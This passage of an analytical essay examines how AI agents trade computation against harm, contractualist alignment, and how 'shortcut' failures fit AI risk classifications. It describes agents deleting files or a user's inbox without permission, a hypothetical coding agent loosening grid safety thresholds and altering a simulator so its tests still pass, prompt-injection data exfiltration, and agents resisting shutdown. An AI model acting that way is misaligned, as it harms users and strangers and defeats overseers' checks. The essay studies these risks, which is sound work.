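Many language models now decide how long to reason. Anthropic's developer guide, *Adaptive thinking*, says that Claude considers the complexity of each request and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. Developers can set a general level of effort or ask for more thought on a particular message. The guide doesn't mention the harm a wrong answer could do as a reason to think longer, but developers could ask for more thought before an irreversible action.

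Researchers often train models to make this choice by rewarding correct answers and penalising length. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model to begin each answer by choosing no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. On a set of maths problems, its average response shrank from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while its accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 percent. That is one more wrong answer for about every 142,000 tokens saved. If a million tokens cost $10, the saving is about $1.40 per extra mistake, which is worthwhile in maths practice but far too small to justify a mistake when an agent is deleting files.

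More careful methods vary the penalty on long reasoning with the difficulty of the question. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a scientific model whose training favours shorter answers only when they are correct and the model already answers the question correctly most of the time. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that longer reasoning mainly helps on questions that a model can solve some of the time, and that allocating reasoning on this basis raised accuracy by up to 4 percent while cutting reasoning length by 37 percent. None of these methods penalises a mistake more heavily because it would hurt someone.

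A model trained this way could learn to reason at length about a hard puzzle but very little about a deletion that looks easy. Whether it does so outside maths is uncertain. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports answers 28 to 40 percent shorter with little loss of accuracy, but acknowledges measuring only reasoning tasks.

Some training rewards avoiding harm. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) combines a length penalty with a reward for safe answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training a coding agent alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarding the agent for not reverting them. This reward gives the agent a reason to check whose work it is about to overwrite. But it covers one kind of harm to the agent's own user, so it may do little to protect other people whose data the agent can reach.

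He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured whether models reason longer when a mistake would be worse. They rated software repairs by the consequences of failure, from a wrong log message to silent data corruption. Qwen3-8B's reasoning length was unrelated to the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned 20.5 percent longer on the most serious repairs than on the least serious, and o4-mini 31.4 percent longer. These increases are small if a mistake in the least serious repairs confuses a reader for a minute and one in the most serious takes weeks to fix. All three models are now old, and newer ones may adjust more.

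He and colleagues propose giving extra computation to the tasks with the largest value of

$$w_x\,\Delta_x$$

where *w<sub>x</sub>* is the cost of failing at task *x* and Δ<sub>x</sub> is how much the extra computation raises the chance of success. If extra computation raises the chance of fixing a typo by 30 points and the typo costs 1, the gain is 0.3. If it raises the chance of getting a database change right by only 2 points, but a failure costs 100, the gain is 2.

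The researchers couldn't predict Δ<sub>x</sub> in advance, so they ranked tasks by consequences alone, which a small model estimated from the bug descriptions. The model recognised 39 of the 44 most serious repairs and rated none of the 44 as low-consequence. They then sent a quarter of 300 repairs to strong systems and the rest to weak ones. This fixed 19.4 percent of the most serious bugs when they chose the quarter at random, 29.0 percent when they chose it by predicted difficulty, and 51.1 percent when they chose it by predicted consequences. Overall accuracy stayed at about 18 percent, so choosing by consequences fixed more serious bugs but fewer minor ones.

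This is a fairly convincing answer to the regress, because a rough guess about the stakes took little work and was good enough. But the researchers judged success using another language model's ratings, and nobody measured real damage. On maths problems, choosing by difficulty also worked better than choosing by stakes, unless the worst mistakes were about 30 times as bad as the mildest.

The kind of extra computation also matters. In a study by He and colleagues, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight attempts at a repair instead of one raised the share of repairs with at least one success from 14.2 to 37.0 percent, while a larger thinking budget brought no consistent improvement. Eight attempts are useful only if there is a way to identify a successful one, which in this case was a set of tests.

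Longer reasoning made models safer in one study of harmful requests and less safe in another. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a model had to infer a harmful aim from details scattered through a long text. It responded safely 27.0 percent of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6 percent at medium and 80.4 percent at high. But *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 complied with harmful requests more often when they could reason for longer, and least often with reasoning off. When the stakes are high, an agent may therefore do better to run a test or ask the user than to reason for longer.

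### Resource-rational contractualism

If an AI agent should consider harm to other people when deciding how much to compute, someone has to decide how much those people's interests count. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from contractualism, the view that people should settle conflicts in ways that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Getting everyone together to negotiate is rarely practical, so they propose that AI systems use approximations that take fewer resources and choose among them according to the case.

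The most thorough method is to ask the people involved. Simulating the agreement they would reach takes less effort, and applying an existing rule, such as not reading a colleague's private files, takes the least. Levine and colleagues see many rules as the stored results of earlier agreements. An agent can rely on a rule in familiar cases and return to the reasoning behind it when circumstances change. For example, a town may ban noise after 10 pm, but if every neighbour has agreed to a New Year's Eve party, enforcing the ban protects nobody.

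They suggest choosing the method *m* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\right]$$

Here *x<sub>m</sub>* is the arrangement the method produces, Δ*u<sub>i</sub>* is how much person *i* gains from it compared with no cooperation, and *C* measures the resources the method uses. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that benefit everyone. The stranger whose files an agent might delete is one of the *N* people, so the agent can't treat thinking as worthless just because its own user has nothing to lose.

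However, the formula's result depends on the units used. Suppose simulated bargaining would find an arrangement from which two people each gain 10, while a rule would find none, and the extra computation for bargaining counts as a loss of 150. The product of the gains is 100, which is less than 150, so the agent should use the rule. If we measure everything in units half as large, the gains become 20 each and the loss becomes 300. The product is now 400, which is more than 300, so the agent should bargain, although nothing about the situation has changed. Someone has to choose the scale, and that choice determines how heavily computation counts against the gains. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to express their idea.

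They tested the idea by prompting DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini to decide 240 cases involving AI agents. In half of them, breaking a rule would do little harm and benefit everyone. In one such case, an assistant can save a project and a colleague's job only by taking a work email from that colleague's private archive while she is unreachable. In the other half, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small benefit to one party.

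Models that only applied rules used few tokens and did well on the second kind of case but badly on the first. Models that always simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both kinds but used the most tokens. Models that first chose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and token use. The prompt helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

The results show that models can follow the method, but they are weaker evidence that the method finds what people would accept. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers by asking what would benefit everyone, and the bargaining prompt told the models to work out the same thing. Breaking the rule was correct in every case where the two methods disagreed, so the test couldn't detect a model that reasoned its way to breaking a rule it should have kept.

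That risk matters for standing instructions. An agent told to ask before deleting anything could imagine that its user would agree to lose some old emails, and delete them without asking. The full theory allows the agent to ask real people, but the prompt offered only rules and simulated bargaining. For irreversible actions, it would probably be safer if a simulation could stop an agent from acting but never replace a person's permission.

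The prompt also reserved bargaining for cases that were both unusual and at least moderately important. The agent would therefore use the quick rule for a familiar action with high stakes, such as deleting files. That is fine if the rule is "never delete without asking", but if the rule is "delete anything older than a year", the agent would have no reason to think again before deleting the only copy of an old file.

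## Where shortcut harms fit in classifications of AI risk

Researchers usually classify AI risks to decide which ones to work on, so a harm's category can affect whether anyone tries to prevent it. The main schemes put the pavement robot in different categories because they define misalignment differently, and some shortcut harms don't clearly fit any of the schemes.

### What each scheme counts as misalignment

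In 2016 Amodei and colleagues grouped accidents by where the design process went wrong. In the first group, the designer writes the wrong objective. In the second, the designer has a way to evaluate the right objective but can't practically use it often, so the system has to guess from a few samples. For example, a cleaning robot could ask people whether they had lost something before throwing it away, but it couldn't ask about every sweet wrapper. In the third group, the objective is right and the system would behave well if it had perfect beliefs, but it learned from too little data or uses a model that can't represent enough of the world.

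The pavement robot fits none of these groups well. Its stored odds of a slide are already correct, so better data wouldn't help. The second group also involves saving effort, but there the effort saved is in finding out what people want, whereas the robot skipped working out what its own actions would do. The robot's reduced model can't represent slides, as in the third group, but the robot also has the full model and doesn't use it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the original problems to real cases to find what such frameworks miss, and the robot suggests one more gap.

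Paul Christiano, who also worked on the 2016 paper, defined alignment by motive in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). By his definition, an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An aligned assistant might still buy apples for someone who prefers oranges, miss an action's bad side effect, or misjudge when it is acceptable to interrupt and so not ask a question it should have asked. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property intent alignment. Most shortcut harms aren't misalignment by this definition, though he admits it is unclear what "motive" means for an AI system.

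In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) lists misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions as separate risks. Its examples of misaligned goals include an assistant that misunderstands a request to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Christiano's definition would count that assistant as aligned, provided it was trying to help. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the document, points out that execution errors cover only mistakes by a model that understood its task. It suggests dividing misaligned goals by why the model is trying to do the wrong thing. This would help classify harms from compaction, because a faulty summary and a malicious website can both leave an agent with the wrong task but need different fixes.

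A shortcut is normally a failure of capability on Mikulik's two axes of capability and alignment. One commenter on Mikulik's post gives an example close to the pavement robot. Robots that plan by searching often do badly by their own reward function in new surroundings, because finding a good plan is too hard for the search. The commenter concedes that someone could infer a different reward from the robot's behaviour and call the failure misalignment, but thinks this goes too far. However, Mikulik was describing how systems behave in new situations, and the pavement robot would go too fast even on a familiar street.

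Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse means that a user deliberately does harm with the system, and structural risks arise from interactions between many people, organisations and AI systems. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. If the system doesn't know that its output will cause such harm, the paper classes it as a mistake. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.

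The DeepMind researchers use "know" broadly. They count a system as knowing the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the system or its training, even if the system couldn't put it into words. They call such reasons intrinsic and include heuristics learned in training, which they compare to a person's unconscious biases. Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. If an assistant jokes about death and nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral, the joke counts as a mistake. But a model that recommends walking to the car wash is following a cue it learned in training, so its bad advice seems to count as misalignment.

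*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies the economics of delegation to AI. In delegation, a principal hands a task to an agent, which may have different aims or do things the principal can't see. The paper uses three axes. The objectives axis measures how well the system's formal objective captures what people want. The information axis measures how well people can observe and verify what the system does, not what the system knows about its surroundings, such as whether a robot knows that the paving is slippery. The principals axis covers whose interests count, from the company that builds a system to people who never chose to use it. None of the axes measures computation, so the scheme captures a shortcut mainly on the information axis, when people don't know that the system is taking it.

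### Four cases

The table applies five of these schemes to the pavement robot, Summer Yue's inbox, the advice to walk to the car wash, and the agent that skipped a check because it undervalued a stranger's files. It assumes Yue is right about compaction. The published schemes don't classify these cases, so the entries are interpretations.

| Scheme | Pavement robot | Deleted inbox | Car-wash answer | Skipped check |
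|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of design (2016) | No clear place | No clear place | Poor data or a limited model | Wrong objective |
| Intent alignment (2018) | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | Depends on what the user wants |
| Capability and alignment (2019) | Capability failure | Capability failure, possibly followed by an alignment failure | Probably a capability failure | Alignment failure |
| Four risk areas (2025) | Mistake or misalignment | Depends on what counts as the system | Misalignment | Misalignment |
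| Objectives, information, principals (2026) | Information, if the owner didn't know about the shortcut | Information | Information | Objectives and principals |

The schemes differ least on the skipped check, which most of them classify as a problem with the objective. Intent alignment is the exception because it depends on what one person wants. If the user doesn't care about strangers' files either, the agent may be trying to do exactly what the user wants.

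The pavement robot is harder to place in DeepMind's scheme, because the paper supports calling its harm either misalignment or a mistake. The reason for the harm is entirely inside the system, whose planner ignores slides even though the system holds the odds of one. That makes the reason intrinsic and the harm misalignment. But the researchers give only two sources of misalignment, a flawed specification and a learned goal that fails in new situations, and the robot has neither. It also causes harm without realising it, which is the short definition of a mistake, and the researchers say that mistakes can come from a lack of capabilities.

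They warn that their four areas overlap and leave gaps because they grouped risks by remedy. It may therefore be fairer to classify a shortcut harm by asking which remedy would work. For misalignment, they propose informed oversight, in which an overseer knows everything the system knows and judges its outputs correctly. An overseer with the robot's cost function and odds could reject the fast trip, but only by doing the calculation that the robot skipped. Such an overseer wouldn't have helped the cars that stopped for seagulls, because it would have lacked the same fact the cars did. In this respect the pavement robot is more like a misaligned system than like one that lacks information.

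The inbox deletion was a mistake if the system consists of only the model and the summary, because the missing rule was then outside the system, like the funeral. But if the system also includes the agent program and the saved conversation, it contained the rule when the inbox was deleted.

### When an agent knows that it skipped a check

Suppose the file-deleting agent gives full weight to a stranger's loss and has concluded that a check is worthwhile. It skips the check anyway and deletes the only copy of something important, knowing that it skipped the check but not what the check would have shown.

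Nothing is obviously wrong with this agent's objective, data or model, so the case doesn't fit the 2016 grouping. The agent could have run the check, so this isn't clearly a capability failure. Christiano's definition depends on whether the agent was trying to do what its user wanted, but people can try more or less hard, and his example of an aligned assistant is "trying their hardest". If the agent recorded the skipped check where its owner could see it, the owner wasn't missing any information about what it did, so LaCroix's information axis may not cover the case either.

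Under DeepMind's scheme, the agent knew only that there was a 2 percent chance of harm. The broad definition of knowing would still make this misalignment, because the reason for skipping the check was somewhere in the system, but it would also cover an agent that had never thought of checking. Criminal law distinguishes between these cases in people. Someone who consciously takes an unjustified risk is reckless, even without knowing that harm will follow, while someone who never noticed the risk is at most negligent.

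The difference is useful for AI systems too. An agent that knows it is skipping a check may mention this in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. But the monitor has nothing to find if the agent never thought of checking, so developers would do better to build the check into the agent program.

### Are mistakes less dangerous?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves mistakes out of its detailed plans. The DeepMind researchers think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, which they define as harm serious enough to significantly damage humanity. They argue that when there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can greatly reduce the risk, as it already has for human mistakes, and that when there is one, defences strong enough to stop a deliberate attack should also stop an accident. They also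 note that many people are already working to make AI more capable, which reduces mistakes.

They allow two exceptions. An AI system could invent a dangerous technology without realising what it might do, and armed forces might deploy unreliable AI in high-stakes settings because they are competing with rivals.

They recommend four measures against mistakes, and the pavement robot shows what each one requires:

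- Making the system more capable works if the designers spend the extra computing power on considering slides, instead of on planning the same routes faster.
- Keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes would mean, on the robot's smaller scale, keeping it away from roads.
- A shield, which verifies that each action is safe before the system carries it out, could stop the robot from speeding beside the kerb. It would be useless if it relied on the same reduced model.
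- Staged deployment starts in low-stakes settings and moves on as developers fix problems. But a robot that slid harmlessly in an empty corridor might give nobody a reason to fix its planner, just as Yue's small test inbox taught her little about compaction.

These measures seem sensible, but the expectation that mistakes will fade as systems improve is weaker for shortcuts than for other mistakes. People take shortcuts to save money and time, and a better system doesn't remove that motive. In the earlier example, each deletion has a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and a check that costs 5 catches 90 percent of these cases. With the check, the expected loss per deletion is

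$$0.02\times0.1\times1{,}000=2$$

Now suppose a better model makes the mistake only 0.2 percent of the time. The check would prevent an expected loss of just 1.8, so a sensible owner drops it. The expected loss is then

$$0.002\times1{,}000=2$$

The model makes a tenth as many mistakes, but they do as much total harm as before because the owner uses the whole improvement to save 5 on each deletion. A further improvement would reduce the harm, unless the owner also used the better model for more deletions or riskier ones.

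Real systems give mixed evidence on whether particular shortcuts disappear. The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested always opened the second customer record, which older models often ignored. But KataGo remained vulnerable to the circular attack even with far more search, and models with million-token context windows still need compaction on long jobs.

The owner in this example bears the losses, so dropping the check is at least fair. But if the losses fell on a stranger and the owner counted only a tenth of them, the owner would skip the check even with the older model, where the expected loss is 20 per deletion. Amodei and colleagues noticed this problem in 2016, when they described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for harms to people outside a transaction. LaCroix expects misalignment to be most consequential where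 the people affected by a system are not the people who build it, use it or profit from it. Safety engineering works only if someone pays for it, and the people with the most to lose may have no say in whether that happens.

A shortcut can also lead to the kind of failure that DeepMind considers more dangerous, as happened when compaction rewrote the agent's task in the simulated inbox. The DeepMind researchers describe a similar risk in systems that split a job into nested subtasks. The part working on a subtask may stop tracking the main goals and constraints, and the part that combines the results may lack information about how the others produced them.

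A good defense of DeepMind's ranking is that an agent taking a shortcut isn't working against the people who want to correct it. The pavement robot won't resist when an engineer changes its planner, and an agent that has lost a rule will often follow it again once someone repeats it. By contrast, Mikulik points out that a capable agent with the wrong objective might hinder attempts to shut it down.

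Marklund and colleagues support this reply with the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to write a change that anyone accepted, let alone one that caused a blackout. A highly capable agent might do much more harm if its objective rewarded it for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could prevent them by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger them. It could then alter the simulator so that its code still passed.

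This example shows that an incompetent agent may be fairly safe, but an agent that takes a shortcut can be competent at everything else. It could write good code that engineers routinely accept, but skip the one test that would have exposed a dangerous setting. There also isn't always time to correct a mistake, as with Ariane 5, which was in the air for about 40 seconds. And if a company runs thousands of copies of one model, they may all take the same shortcut, so using one copy to check another could fail as Ariane's backup unit did.

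The DeepMind researchers' ranking is probably right for harm on the scale they have in mind. An agent trying to get past a series of safeguards can look for a way through each one, whereas an accident gets past them all only by chance or because they share a flaw. But the threshold for severe harm is far above the 28 deaths at Dhahran, so the ranking gives little guidance on how much to spend preventing accidents of that size, or the far more common loss of someone's files.

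### A new category or separate findings

Classifications of AI risk could add a category for shortcut harms. A separate category might attract attention and funding, but investigators would then have to choose between it and the existing ones, and many incidents, such as the loss of Ariane 5, fit several.

Another option is to keep the existing schemes and divide their categories by the source of the harm. DeepMind's "mistakes" category, for example, could be divided into mistakes from missing information and mistakes from skipped computation. This would help people plan research, because supplying the missing information addresses only the first kind. An agent that had the information but didn't use it needs more time, a better planner or a compulsory check. The division wouldn't help much with the inbox case, where the shortcut may also have changed the goal.

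Investigators could instead record goal, information and computation as three separate findings for each incident:

| Case | Was the objective wrong? | Did the agent lack information? | Did a shortcut contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement robot | No | No | Yes |
| Cars that stopped for seagulls | No | Yes | No |
| Yue's inbox, by her account | Not her request, but possibly the summary | No, if the program had saved her rule | Yes |
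| Ariane 5 | Partly, in the rule to shut down after an error | Yes | Yes |
| Skipped check | Yes | No | Yes, because of the wrong objective |

Aviation investigators look for causes at four levels, from the organisation down to the unsafe act itself, so one accident can have causes at every level. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach to AI, looking for factors in the system's design, in the context of its use, and in the agent's observation, understanding and decisions. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, for example, poor input filtering is a factor in the design and the page is a factor in the context. The developer can improve the filter, and someone else can block the page.

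Their framework lists a limited budget of computation, time or tokens as part of the context. It would classify the decision to use a reduced model as part of the system's design, and the overlooked danger as a cognitive error. An investigator could therefore record every part of a shortcut failure without stating that a shortcut caused the harm. Adding a separate finding on computation would let the investigator record that cause.

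Making three findings takes more work than assigning one label, and the evidence is often missing. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. They want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and to give these to investigators who ask. Without such records, many findings would have to be "unknown". That is better than guessing, especially since no one can tell a bad goal from a bad planner from behaviour alone. A "yes" under computation should rest on specific evidence, such as a summary that omits a rule or a rerun in which more computation removed the harm.

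Counts of these findings could also be misleading. Atherton (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, numbered 1471 to 1618. Number 1542 is Yue's loss of her emails, which happened in February. Atherton explains that some of the new entries came from older reporting or from systematic searches on one subject, which can produce clusters. A jump in shortcut findings could therefore occur simply because the editors had worked through a backlog of similar cases.

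Of these options, separate findings work best for incident records, because investigators don't have to choose a single cause for each accident. Dividing mistakes by source would be more useful in research plans, where people have to choose what to work on. Incident records could also include a fourth finding, taken from LaCroix's principals axis, on who bore the loss. If the agent's owner bore it, the owner already has a reason to pay for the missing check, but if a stranger did, someone other than the owner may have to require the check.
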